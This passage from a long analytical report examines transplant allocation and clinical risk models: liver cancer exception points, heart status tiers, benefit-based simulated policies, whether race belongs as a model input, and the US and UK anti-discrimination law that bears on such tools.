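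The usual correction is to count each remaining very sick patient twice, to represent both themselves and one who left. This gives (20 × 2 + 10)/200, which is 25% again. The method, called inverse probability of censoring weighting, works only if the records contain whatever made doctors choose one patient over another. If they picked the 50 frailest and nobody recorded frailty, the corrected rate is still too low. The method also fails if every patient of some kind gets a transplant, because nobody is left to count twice.

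The date from which a study measures survival also matters. Many older studies used the day a patient joined the list, but Goudsmit and colleagues point out that American patients accept a liver six to eight months later on average. By then the disease has usually progressed, or treatment has shrunk the tumour, so test results from the day of listing are out of date.

### Exception points for liver cancer, 2002 to 2019

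The US began to rank patients waiting for a liver by MELD, a score based on blood tests, in February 2002. The score doesn't measure the danger from a tumour, so patients with hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC) got a fixed number of points instead. They got 24 points if the tumour was smaller than 2 cm, and 29 if it was larger but still within the Milan criteria, the usual limits for a transplant (one tumour of up to 5 cm, or two or three of up to 3 cm each). Policymakers chose these numbers so that the risk of a tumour growing past the limits would match the risk of death for someone with the same MELD score.

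This proved much too generous. By 2005, patients with tumours under 2 cm received no points for them, and the rest received 22 points, with about three more for every three months of waiting. The increases depended only on waiting time, so a patient whose tumour hadn't changed in six months still went from 22 points to 28.

David Goldberg and colleagues checked in 2012 whether the points matched the risk. Of 6,246 HCC patients who joined the list with 22 points, 4.1% died or became too ill for a transplant within 90 days, compared with 11.0% of patients without cancer whose blood tests gave them 21 to 23 points. The gap was wider for HCC patients who had waited long enough to reach 28 points, at 3.0% against 23.6% for other patients with 27 to 29. Selection explains part of this, since patients with fast-growing tumours had often dropped out before they could reach 28 points. That also means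 the extra points were going to patients whose cancers had turned out to be slow-growing.

In October 2015 the US made HCC patients compete on their blood-test score alone for their first six months, and capped their exception points at 34, which kept them below the sickest patients. *HCC and Liver Transplantation Following the Recent Allocation Policy Change* (Ishaque, Massie and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect in 30,689 registrants. In the year before the change, HCC patients received livers at 3.07 times the rate of patients without cancer who had similar blood-test scores, age, sex and race. In the first eight months after the change, the ratio fell to 1.96.

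The same study complicates the charge of over-priority. Before the change, HCC patients also died or dropped out at 1.72 times the rate of other patients while still waiting. After Ishaque and colleagues accounted for HCC patients getting transplants sooner, the two groups had about the same chance of dying or dropping out (ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.26). So if fairness means that people with equal blood tests have an equal chance of dying on the list, the old rule roughly achieved it.

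Goldberg instead matched an HCC patient on 22 points with a patient whose liver disease had earned 22 points, so the two were competing for the same liver. Ishaque and colleagues matched an HCC patient whose blood-test score was 12 with another patient who scored 12 and wasn't close to getting a liver anyway. Both findings can be true, but Goldberg's comparison is the relevant one for judging who loses out when HCC patients get points.

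After the 2015 change, the ratio for death or dropout was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.07), so the delay did not visibly harm HCC patients. This is fairly weak reassurance because the study ended in May 2016, and even someone who joined the list on the first day of the new rule wouldn't have received any points until that April.

Since May 2019, HCC patients who have waited six months have received a score three points below the median at transplant in their area, according to *Shrinking Giants*, a review of HCC treatment before transplant by Prejac, Kekez and colleagues (2026). If the median is 30, they get 27, and their points no longer rise as they wait longer. Goudsmit and colleagues report that HCC patients still had shorter waits, more transplants and fewer deaths than other patients.

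European data support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In a 2017 analysis of Eurotransplant, which shares organs among eight European countries, 22.6% of patients with HCC exceptions died or became too sick for a transplant, compared with 34.3% of patients without any exceptions. Prejac and colleagues cite this difference as a sign that HCC patients had an advantage. But HCC patients usually have healthier livers, so some of the gap would exist under any rule, and we can't tell how much from these raw percentages.

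### One benefit model for patients with and without cancer

Goudsmit and colleagues compared HCC patients who had exception points with patients who had neither cancer nor any other exception, and asked how many points HCC should be worth if both groups were ranked by the same measure. Their data run from January 2010 to 30 April 2019, two weeks before the median rule began, so they cover the era of fixed points.

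They took a snapshot of the waiting list every two weeks and predicted survival afresh from each one, using the patients' latest test results and the weighting described above. This produced 22.8 million rows of data. They defined benefit as the difference in expected years of life over the next five years:

benefit = ∫₀⁵ [S_with(t) − S_without(t)] dt

S(t) is the probability of being alive after t years, with or without the transplant. The benefit is the area between the two survival curves.

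The table gives their averages for patients whose cancers were within the Milan criteria. The last column is interpolated from the averages for patients without cancer.

| Blood-test score at transplant | Years gained, no cancer | Years gained, HCC | Share of HCC recipients | Score at which a patient without cancer gains as much as the HCC patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | −0.12 | 0.39 | 32% | about 11 |
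| 10–13 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 30% | about 15 |
| 14–17 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 18% | about 19 |
| 18–21 | 1.65 | 2.01 | 9% | about 22 |
| 22–25 | 2.20 | 2.37 | 5% | about 25 |
| 26–29 | 2.61 | 2.70 | 3% | about 28 |
| 30–34 | 3.01 | 2.82 | 2% | about 30 |
| 35–40 | 3.38 | 2.90 | 3% | about 31 |

On this measure, cancer justifies a bonus of about three and a half points for a patient with a low score. The bonus shrinks to about one point for scores in the high twenties and becomes a penalty above 30. No flat award can match this pattern. An award of 22 raises a score of 8 by 14 points, about four times what the benefit justifies, and adds nothing to a score of 25.

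The median rule doesn't fix this either. If the local median were 27, every HCC patient would get 24 points, which is 5 to 13 more than the table supports for the 80% of HCC recipients who scored below 18.

In the worked example, the diagnosis gave little information about an individual's risk. For liver transplants, it carries some useful information, but the blood tests carry most of it. On average, a transplant added 2.30 years for patients without cancer and 1.19 for those with HCC, a gap of 1.1 years. From the lowest scores to the highest, the gain varies by 3.5 years within the first group and 2.5 years within the second.

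The table's reliability depends on its estimates of survival without a transplant, which nobody observed. Berry and Ioannou, using the same national data in 2015, concluded that HCC patients in the US gained little or nothing from a transplant, or even lost by it. Goudsmit and colleagues found a gain at every score. They think the earlier study overestimated how long HCC patients survive on the waiting list, a criticism other researchers had already made. A different method of estimating survival without a transplant was therefore enough to change the conclusion.

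Goudsmit and colleagues chose the five-year limit partly because predictions further ahead are less certain. But Prejac and colleagues report that 50% to 61.5% of patients within the Milan criteria are alive ten years after a transplant. The formula gives no benefit to an HCC patient with a healthy liver who would die in year six without a transplant and in year fifteen with one. The limit probably understates the gain for patients like him more than for those with failing livers, most of whom would die within five years without a transplant. The UK score has the same limit.

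The published averages also seem to contain a mistake. Goudsmit and colleagues report results separately for patients whose tumours had been too large until treatment shrank them. These patients gain as much as the other HCC patients in every score band, yet their overall average gain is 1.45 years, compared with 1.19 for the others. Since their scores were slightly lower, their average should be about 1.05. Either the band figures or the total must be wrong, so it is safer not to rely on the results for this group.

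Finally, the model covers only two kinds of patient. Goudsmit and colleagues left out 6,962 people who had exception points for other diseases, such as primary sclerosing cholangitis, a scarring disease of the bile ducts. A single benefit score for the whole list would need to include them, but each of those diseases has far fewer records.

### Separating cancer patients from each other

Liu and colleagues used 30,565 HCC candidates, from 2002 to 2022, to work out who among them gains most. They fitted the model on half of these patients and tested it on the other half. The result is short enough to calculate by hand:

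months gained = 0.65 × (M − 6) + 1.99 × (T − 2.25) + 0.68 × log₂(AFP)

M is an updated version of MELD, with a minimum of 6. T is the tumour burden, √(d² + n²), where d is the diameter of the largest tumour in centimetres and n is the number of tumours. A single 2 cm tumour, the smallest that earns exception points, has a T of about 2.24, so the middle term starts at roughly zero.

The formula gives a gain of 1.3 months to a patient with one 2 cm tumour, an AFP of 4 and a healthy liver with a MELD score of 6. It gives 11.5 months to a patient with the same liver function but a single 5 cm tumour and an AFP of 400. Both are within the Milan criteria, so US policy gives them equal priority. A third patient, with the same tumour size and AFP as the first but a MELD score of 18, gains 9.1 months. In the formula, growth from 2 cm to 5 cm counts for about as much as nine points of MELD.

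By contrast, Goudsmit and colleagues found that neither AFP nor total tumour diameter correlated well with benefit. The difference may be due to when patients were studied. Goudsmit and colleagues measured patients at transplant, when treatment had already shrunk many tumours and the worst cases had dropped out. Most of their HCC recipients had an AFP below 25, which leaves little variation for a model to use. Liu and colleagues studied candidates, including those who never got a liver.

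In the formula, a higher AFP always means a larger gain and so a higher place in the queue. But Prejac and colleagues warn that a rising AFP, even when scans look stable, can mean an aggressive cancer and may be a reason not to transplant. The registry includes deaths after a recurrence, so the formula should allow for them on average, but a single coefficient can't describe a benefit that rises with AFP up to some level and then falls. An allocator would also need an upper limit on AFP.

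Liu and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.91 and an R² of 0.87. The R² is the square of the 0.93 correlation with their own modelled benefit. They drew the test patients at random from the same registry and years, so the test doesn't show how well the formula would work for patients from another country or decade. During those twenty years, the exception rules and the treatments used to control tumours before a transplant changed several times.

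The formula also ranks HCC patients only against each other. An allocator could keep the median-minus-three award as the average for the HCC group and use the formula to move individuals above or below it. This would help the HCC patients most likely to drop out but leave the balance between HCC and other diseases unchanged.

### Hearts: six tiers against a mortality score

American heart allocation also uses group rules, but it groups patients mainly by treatment rather than diagnosis. In October 2018, six statuses replaced the previous three tiers for adult candidates, with Status 1 the most urgent. Most people who meet the standard criteria for Status 1 are on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Most in Status 2 have a balloon pump in the aorta.

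This is a problem because a doctor can treat the same failing heart with drugs or with a temporary pump, and the pump gives the patient a higher status. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) cites cardiologists who predicted, when the new tiers were introduced, that they would lead hospitals to use more pumps.

Splitting three tiers into six may have helped patients on the waiting list. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, a study of high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO, found that 19% died or deteriorated while waiting before the change and 7% after it. But the change also redefined who counted as high-urgency, so the two groups may not be comparable. Waiting-list deaths have also fallen among children, but Stanford Medicine (2024) reported that the new rules did not seem to be the cause. Christopher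 Almond, who worked on that analysis, said the system was not ranking children by their actual risk.

The adult tiers do not order patients well either. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, described an analysis of 32,294 candidates in which people in Status 5 had worse survival than those in Status 4, while Statuses 4 and 6 did not differ significantly. *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System*, a preprint on 19,275 candidates, reports an AUC of 0.71 for the tiers and calls them poorly calibrated. The calibration slope doesn't support that conclusion, since it is 0.94 (interval 0.66 to 1.21) and the ideal is 1. The preprint also found that the tiers understate the risk of the most critically ill, which is more worrying.

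Zhang, Narang, Jasseron and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, used the records of 16,905 candidates to build the US candidate risk score (US-CRS), an individual alternative to the six statuses. The score runs from 0 to 50 and uses five blood measurements and two facts about heart pumps to predict death within six weeks without a transplant. They fitted it on 70% of transplant centres and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.79, against 0.68 for the six statuses.

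In *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026) then used the score to examine exceptions. A doctor who thinks a patient is sicker than the criteria suggest can ask a regional board for a higher status. Between 2018 and 2024, 38.6% of candidates used such a request, and boards refused fewer than 5% of requests. The title of another registry study, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, suggests that the process is too slow to be much of a check.

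In the 30% of centres that Zhang and colleagues held back for testing, more than half of the patients in Status 1 and Status 2 held that status by exception. Fatma and colleagues looked at how many had a score below 40, which puts a patient outside the riskiest fifth.

| | Median score | Share below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Status 1, standard criteria | 50 | 2% |
| Status 1, by exception | 45 | 33% |
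| Status 2, standard criteria | 46 | 19% |
| Status 2, by exception | 42 | 41% |

In Statuses 3 and 4 the pattern reversed, and patients with exceptions generally had higher scores than those without. About two thirds of the exceptions in Status 1 also went to people with high scores, so some exceptions work as intended.

The comparison for Status 1 is partly circular, though, because ECMO adds to the score, and 72% of the standard group were on it compared with 5% of the exception group. The two groups would differ on the score even if their hearts were equally bad. The blood tests were mixed on whether the exception patients were healthier. Their bilirubin was lower (0.85 against 1.40) and their albumin was higher, both good signs, but their kidneys worked less well.

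Fatma and colleagues also conclude that the score is as accurate for patients with exceptions as for those without. Within Statuses 1 and 2, its AUC was 0.68 for patients with exceptions and 0.72 for the rest. The intervals overlap, but they run from about 0.6 to 0.8, so there could still be a sizeable difference. Both AUCs are also lower than the 0.79 for candidates overall. The score is weakest at telling apart the sickest patients, who are competing hardest for hearts.

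When the committee that sets US heart policy considered Zhang and colleagues' proposal, members worried that the original score did not correct for the censoring problem that also affects livers. In *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, Lyden, White and Parker presented a revised score, fitted to 18,877 patients, that uses the weighting to correct for it. They also counted removal from the list for deterioration as well as death, which added 923 removals to the 765 deaths in the target.

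The revised score also adjusts for the effect of a long-term implanted pump on blood test results. Even so, in 2023 data it somewhat underestimated the risk of Status 2 patients and overestimated that of Status 6 patients. On a shared list, that bias would place some high-risk patients below others who could wait more safely.

Both versions measure only need. To estimate benefit, an allocator would also have to predict survival after the transplant. *Development of a risk score predicting survival after adult heart transplantation (2025)* provides a score for this, based on 9,071 recipients, which could help avoid giving hearts to people who would die soon even with a transplant. Outcomes are harder to predict for heart transplants than for liver transplants. Anagnostides and colleagues modelled how long a transplanted heart lasts using 120 facts about the donor and patient, and their concordance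 index was 0.60, which they say is as good as the best models available.

### Simulated heart policies and blood type

Anagnostides and colleagues used their predictions to simulate different policies on past American waiting lists. Because hospitals turn down most offers, the simulator also has to predict whether a hospital would accept each heart. They trained a model on 756,299 past offers to do this, and it predicted acceptance well, with an AUC of 0.895.

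The simplest policy tested gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it. This policy gained considerably more years in total than the current tiers. Letting hearts travel further also helped, up to a point, as did having hospitals refuse fewer offers. Waiting a day or two to allocate several hearts together, which is possible for some donors, helped too.

The gains are in predicted rather than observed years, and the policy chooses patients by the same kind of prediction that measures its success. Some people who actually received a heart would have kept waiting under the new policy. Nobody knows how their illness would have progressed, so Anagnostides and colleagues assume in the simulation that they stay stable. Those people were often among the sickest, so the assumption understates the risk of passing them over, which probably makes any policy that departs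 from the current one look better than it is.

A policy that is accurate for each individual can still be unfair to a group, such as patients with type O blood. They can only take type O hearts, which suit patients of any blood type, while type AB patients can take any heart. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one AB patient and one O patient. A type O heart arrives, and a policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain most from it chooses the AB patient, whose gain would be slightly larger. Then a type A heart arrives, which goes unused because the O patient can't take it and nobody else is waiting. The total gain is 10. It would have been 19 if the O patient had received the first heart and the AB patient the second.

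The remedy is to subtract from each patient's predicted gain a number that reflects how easily that patient could get a different heart later. Researchers call this number a potential and borrowed the idea from kidney exchange. Suppose the AB patient would gain 10 years from the type O heart and the O patient 9. If AB patients have a potential of 2 and O patients a potential of zero, the adjusted gains are 8 and 9, and the heart goes to the O patient. Anagnostides and colleagues set potentials by blood type alone and report significant improvements over the simple policy.

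That adjustment comes from maximising total years and doesn't depend on wanting to be fair to type O patients. It protects them because they are hard to match. A policy that ranks people only by the gain from the heart available today gives hard-to-match patients no such protection, however accurate its predictions are.

Zilberstein and colleagues went further by letting the potentials depend on many features of the patient, the donor and the rest of the list. They first calculated the best possible allocation given full knowledge of which hearts would arrive, then trained a model to imitate it. Their best policy reached 95% of that upper limit. It beat both the six tiers and their proposed replacement, continuous distribution, which ranks patients by a weighted sum of factors such as urgency and distance. The US already uses that system for lungs, but as of early 2026 it had not settled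 the weights for hearts.

Their objective was total years of life, so the 95% doesn't show how the hearts would be shared between groups. They note that a planner could give extra weight to disadvantaged patients within the same method. Hospitals would also react to any new policy. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives (2026)* argues that current models mostly treat allocation as a fixed problem, even though transplant centres, doctors and regulators each respond to the rules. The revised mortality score is less exposed to such reactions than the tiers, because it relies mostly on blood tests, which are harder to influence than the choice of a pump. But it still counts some pumps, and the simulators assume that doctors will keep treating patients and accepting hearts as they did under the old rules.

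## Model comparisons: age, sex and race as inputs

Liu and colleagues deliberately left age, sex and race out of their liver formula. Researchers measure the effect of such a choice by fitting the same model twice to the same records, once with the variable and once without. They then compare calibration in each group, ranking accuracy, and which patients cross the treatment threshold. When the variable is race, they usually call the two versions race-aware and race-unaware.

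*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness metric. Of the heart disease articles, 26% used separate models for men and women, but none of the 45 articles had separate models by race. Doctors have long treated age and sex as ordinary medical facts, so most of the dispute and most of the evidence concern race.

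### What the predictions lose without race

Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues studied 931,186 American women aged 40 to 74 in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (2025). Their model predicts a woman's six-year risk of advanced breast cancer, which helps doctors decide who needs more frequent or additional scans. Among women screened every year, Black women developed these cancers at about twice the rate of white women (0.083% a year against 0.040%). Without race as an input, the model predicted 39% fewer advanced cancers than Black women had and 28% more than Asian women had.

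Including race hardly changed ranking accuracy. The AUC was 0.682 with race and 0.677 without it. Among Black women, it was slightly higher without race (0.656 against 0.653). A race term, like any constant added to a whole group's scores, barely changes the order within the group. A developer who checked only the AUC would conclude that race was useless.

Including race in the model changes which women are above the risk threshold. Kerlikowske and colleagues classified a woman's risk as intermediate or high if it was in about the top quarter of all predictions. The race-aware model put 58.5% of Black women in this group, compared with 24.1% for the race-unaware model. With the race-unaware model, the share of women with advanced cancer who had been classified as intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5% among Black women and rose from 6.1% to 16.7% among Asian women.

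Of 10,000 Black women screened every year, roughly 50 would develop an advanced cancer over six years. The race-aware model flags about 14 more of those 50, but it also flags about 3,400 more women in total, or about 250 for each additional cancer flagged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra scans do.

The race-aware model's calibration also looks better than it probably is. The ratio of predicted to observed rates is 1.00 in all five racial groups, but a model with a term for each group will reproduce the group averages in the records it learned from. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model would be well calibrated for new patients.

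In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used the records of 4,230 people in Southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. They tested their models on patients whose records were not used to fit them. The model without race was right on average overall, but for Black patients it predicted low risks too high and high risks too low. Adding race mostly fixed this. The table shows results when a predicted risk of 5% or more counted as high, with net benefit as a percentage of the best achievable.

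| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
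| Net benefit, with race | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Net benefit if everyone counts as high risk | 50.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 62.3 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out may lead to worse care for minority patients, but their results only partly support this. The overall share of missed recurrences was about the same with race (7.3%) as without it (7.2%), so including race mainly shifted the misses from Hispanic and Asian patients to white patients. Net benefit rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for Black patients and, slightly, overall. For Hispanic patients, treating everyone as high risk beat both models.

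The numbers are also small. About 60 of the Asian patients had a recurrence, so the drop from 10.0% to 1.6% means missing about one person instead of six.

Khor and colleagues also tried a model that let every risk factor have a different effect in each racial group, and a separate model for each group. Both approaches ranked Hispanic and Asian patients less accurately than the model without race did (0.68 against 0.72), presumably because a few hundred patients are too few to fit that many terms.

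### Why most decisions stay the same

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues asked how much patients gain from the better calibration. They started from race-aware models that American doctors already used for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. To make a race-unaware version of each model, they calculated each person's risk as if that person belonged to each racial group in turn, then averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other risk factors.

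The race-unaware versions were badly calibrated, underestimating the risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer for Black people and overestimating the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. Yet both versions would give the same recommendation to 98% of people for cardiovascular disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer. The race-aware models improved net benefit per 10,000 people by 2.0 for cardiovascular disease, on top of the 388 the race-unaware model achieved. The gain was 0.49 on top of 11 for breast cancer, and 1.76 on top of 158 for lung cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 from any race-aware model.

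The people whose recommendation changes are mostly close to the threshold, where treatment does about as much harm as good. Suppose that treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack does 1 unit of good, and that treating anybody does 0.075 units of harm, so the threshold is a 7.5% risk. If a model estimates a person's risk at 7% when the true risk is 9%, that person misses a treatment with an expected net benefit of 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015 units.

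A mistake can lose more when drugs are scarce. Suppose there are only enough for people rated above 12%. Someone with a true risk of 15% who is rated at 11% then misses out, while someone with a true risk of 10% who is rated at 13% gets the drug. One person is treated either way, so the drug's cost cancels out, and the mistake loses 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 units, more than three times as much. When Coots and colleagues limited statins to the riskiest quarter of people, the race-aware model added about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients, on top of 533.

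This also helps explain why Kerlikowske and colleagues found such large shifts among Black women. They set their threshold at a fixed share of the population, as an allocator would. A big change in a small group can also have little effect on a figure for the whole population, such as 97%.

Coots and colleagues assume that the race-aware models are correct, which guarantees that these models perform better, so the analysis can only measure by how much. They also average race out of the models instead of fitting new ones without it. A new model could make up some of the difference by using variables correlated with race, though the team cites earlier work in which models fitted without race had similar errors.

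### The case against race as an input

Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that algorithms have used race as a stand-in for biology, which has led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They want models to use the underlying social and environmental causes instead. This would also be more accurate if those causes were recorded, because a race term gives a well-paid Black professional with good insurance the same adjustment as a Black patient who has neither high pay nor good insurance.

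Past undertreatment is a harder problem because it can corrupt the outcome the model predicts. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group A and 60% of those in group B. The records then show rates of 18% and 12%. A model that ignores group membership predicts 15% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups. A model that includes it predicts 18% for A and 12% for B, so fewer people from B would get treatment. A comparison of the two models would favour the one that includes group membership, because it fits the records better.

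A race term may also help when records are less informative for one group than another. Family history of cancer, for example, predicts risk less well for people whose relatives' cancers were never diagnosed, but a model without race has to give it the same weight for everyone. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) compared a bowel cancer model without race with one that let family history count differently for Black participants.

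The effect of including race also depends on what the model predicts. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy than white Americans, mainly for social reasons. Coots, Linn and colleagues point out in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that a lung screening model predicting years of life gained may therefore pick up those social differences as well as the benefit of a scan. Including race could raise Black patients' scores in a model of need and lower them in a model of benefit, which matters for transplant scores that subtract one prediction from another.

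Leaving race out of a model doesn't guarantee unbiased predictions. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, the US Veterans Health Administration found racial bias in two of its models, STORM and CAN, neither of which used race.

### Race-free equations

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine in the blood. From 2009, a widely used equation multiplied the result by 1.16 for Black patients, so their kidneys appeared healthier. In the US, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the multiplier would be at about 21 with it, and couldn't start building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

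The race term in the breast cancer model raised Black patients' priority for care, whereas the one in the old kidney function equation lowered it. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, links the old equation to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A replacement without race came out in 2021, and the Veterans Health Administration requires a race-neutral equation in all its hospitals.

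The new equation also has errors. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which equations without race underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for white patients. That error lets patients qualify for a transplant sooner, but it could also lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

According to Coots, Linn and colleagues, the early Framingham cardiovascular risk score had no race term and predicted only coronary heart disease, while Black Americans had higher rates of heart failure. The pooled cohort equations of 2013 added race and were better at predicting first cardiovascular events in Black people. But they relied on old data from people who enrolled in studies between 1968 and 1990, according to *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor's essay in Undark. In 2023 the American Heart Association released the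 PREVENT equations, which leave race out again.

In the test by Wang, Hong and colleagues, PREVENT ranked patients by risk about equally well within the Black, white and Asian groups. That is reassuring, but PREVENT's calibration in each group matters more, as does the number of people in each group who move above or below the threshold for statins. The breast cancer model had similar AUCs for Black women with and without race as an input, yet it missed 39% of their expected cancers.

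Developers don't always report a model's accuracy by race. Coots, Linn and colleagues note that a new calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean is about as accurate overall as the old race-aware one, but that its developers did not publish figures for each racial group.

Lung function equations stopped using race as an input in 2023. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a study of everyone listed for a lung transplant in the US between 2009 and 2015, which found that the race-neutral equations may improve Black patients' access to transplants.

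### When personal data make predictions worse

Telling a model which group a patient belongs to can make its predictions worse for that group, though developers usually assume it can only help. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows this and proposes a test with two conditions. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those from a generic model that doesn't use group membership. Those predictions should also be at least as accurate as the ones the group would get by claiming to belong to another group.

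One of their examples has 101 patients. The disease affects all the young men and old women, and none of the young women or old men.

| Group | Patients with the disease | Patients without | Errors, generic model | Errors, model with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The generic model makes the fewest errors by predicting that nobody is ill. The personalized model adds a fixed amount for being young and another for being female, so it can't represent a case where either one raises the risk but both together don't. It cuts the total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 are for young women, for whom the generic model was always right.

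Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested nine personalized models on each of six medical datasets, most of which grouped patients by age and sex combined. With the simplest and most common type of model, at least one group failed the test on error rate in four datasets, on AUC in five, and on calibration in five. In one dataset of 1,152 patients screened for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall error in the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

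These counts probably overstate the problem. The team used a 10% significance level, and each dataset had four to six groups. Chance alone would make at least one group look worse off than under the generic model in roughly a third to a half of the datasets, unless the team corrected for the number of tests, as the paper recommends. The smallest dataset had 181 patients, leaving about 36 for testing.

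Another comparison added race and sex to a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive care patients with kidney failure. This reduced the error by 1.4 percentage points overall and by 8.1 for white men, but raised it by 2.7 for Black men. For Black women, the error fell by 3.5 points but was still 55.5%, worse than random guessing. A separate model for Black women did far better, but the test set had only about 400 patients, so this result must depend on very few people.

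As a remedy, they suggest giving each group whichever model works best for it. This is sensible with enough records, but Khor and colleagues' results show how separate models can fail when a group has too few.

### Shared decisions and allocation

The personalization test assumes that patients want accurate predictions. Someone deciding whether to take a statin does, because an overestimate or an underestimate could lead to the wrong choice, but someone waiting for a liver is better off with whichever prediction puts them higher on the list, accurate or not.

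*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) bases its recommendations on this distinction. A panel of 14 experts met five times and adopted 31 statements, each supported by at least 75% of the panel.

For shared decisions between a doctor and a patient, the panel would allow race in a model only if its effect is statistically robust, is independent of other information that doctors could collect, and is large enough to change some patients' decisions. For allocation, the panel would base the choice mainly on whether including race reduces disparities. It says developers should also check how the model would distribute treatment between racial groups, and keep checking once it is in use. It also says that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a fair allocation.

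The guidance uses a model of diabetes risk, fitted to data from 1.1 million Americans with raised blood sugar, to illustrate the case for including race. Black patients were about 35% more likely than white patients to develop diabetes, and the model without race underestimated their risk. According to the guidance, if a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of that group without race in the model and 51% with it.

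These percentages are hard to believe as written. The sample was nationally representative, so about one in eight patients should be Black, and nearly all of them would have to be in the top quarter to make up half of it. The figures make more sense as the share of Black patients who would qualify. The direction is still clear and matches the scarcity result of Coots and colleagues.

Ladin and colleagues list three harms of using race: it breaks the principle that institutions shouldn't classify people by race, it encourages the idea that race is biological, and it may make patients trust their doctors less. They know of no direct evidence for the loss of trust. They still recommend telling patients when a model uses race, which would at least let patients object.

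Whether to do a lung scan is a shared decision when there are enough scanners, but it becomes an allocation decision when there aren't. A race-free model that did little harm before a shortage could therefore do much more harm during one.

### What the law says

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to any tool that supports decisions about patient care. The rule doesn't ban race, sex, age or disability as inputs, but since May 2025 hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use them and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, sent in the last days of the Biden administration, calls race "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose. The duty to find and reduce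 risk covers only tools with these inputs, so it would not have made anyone examine STORM or CAN for racial bias.

A federal court struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. According to a 2026 Federal Register notice, the rest of the rule is still in force, including the part on decision tools. Enforcement is less certain. In 2025 the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that the department had removed several online compliance resources and reorganized, which made its intentions unclear.

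KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a larger change. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and under a new rule the department will no longer use disparate impact to establish it. Disparate impact means that a policy treats everyone alike but harms one group more. A complaint that a race-free model underestimates Black women's risk would rely on it. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change could weaken that ban too. American developers now have a stronger legal reason to remove race from a model than to check how that affects each group.

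In England, Scotland and Wales, the Equality Act 2010 has no general defence for treating someone less favourably because of race or sex, so a score that moved patients down a waiting list for either reason would be hard to defend. Treating people differently by age, however, is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, so the UK liver score's use of age may be defensible. A score that doesn't use race can still break the law if it puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the health service can't justify it. Public bodies must also consider a score's effect on equality before adopting it.

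## How the UK liver score was built and simulated

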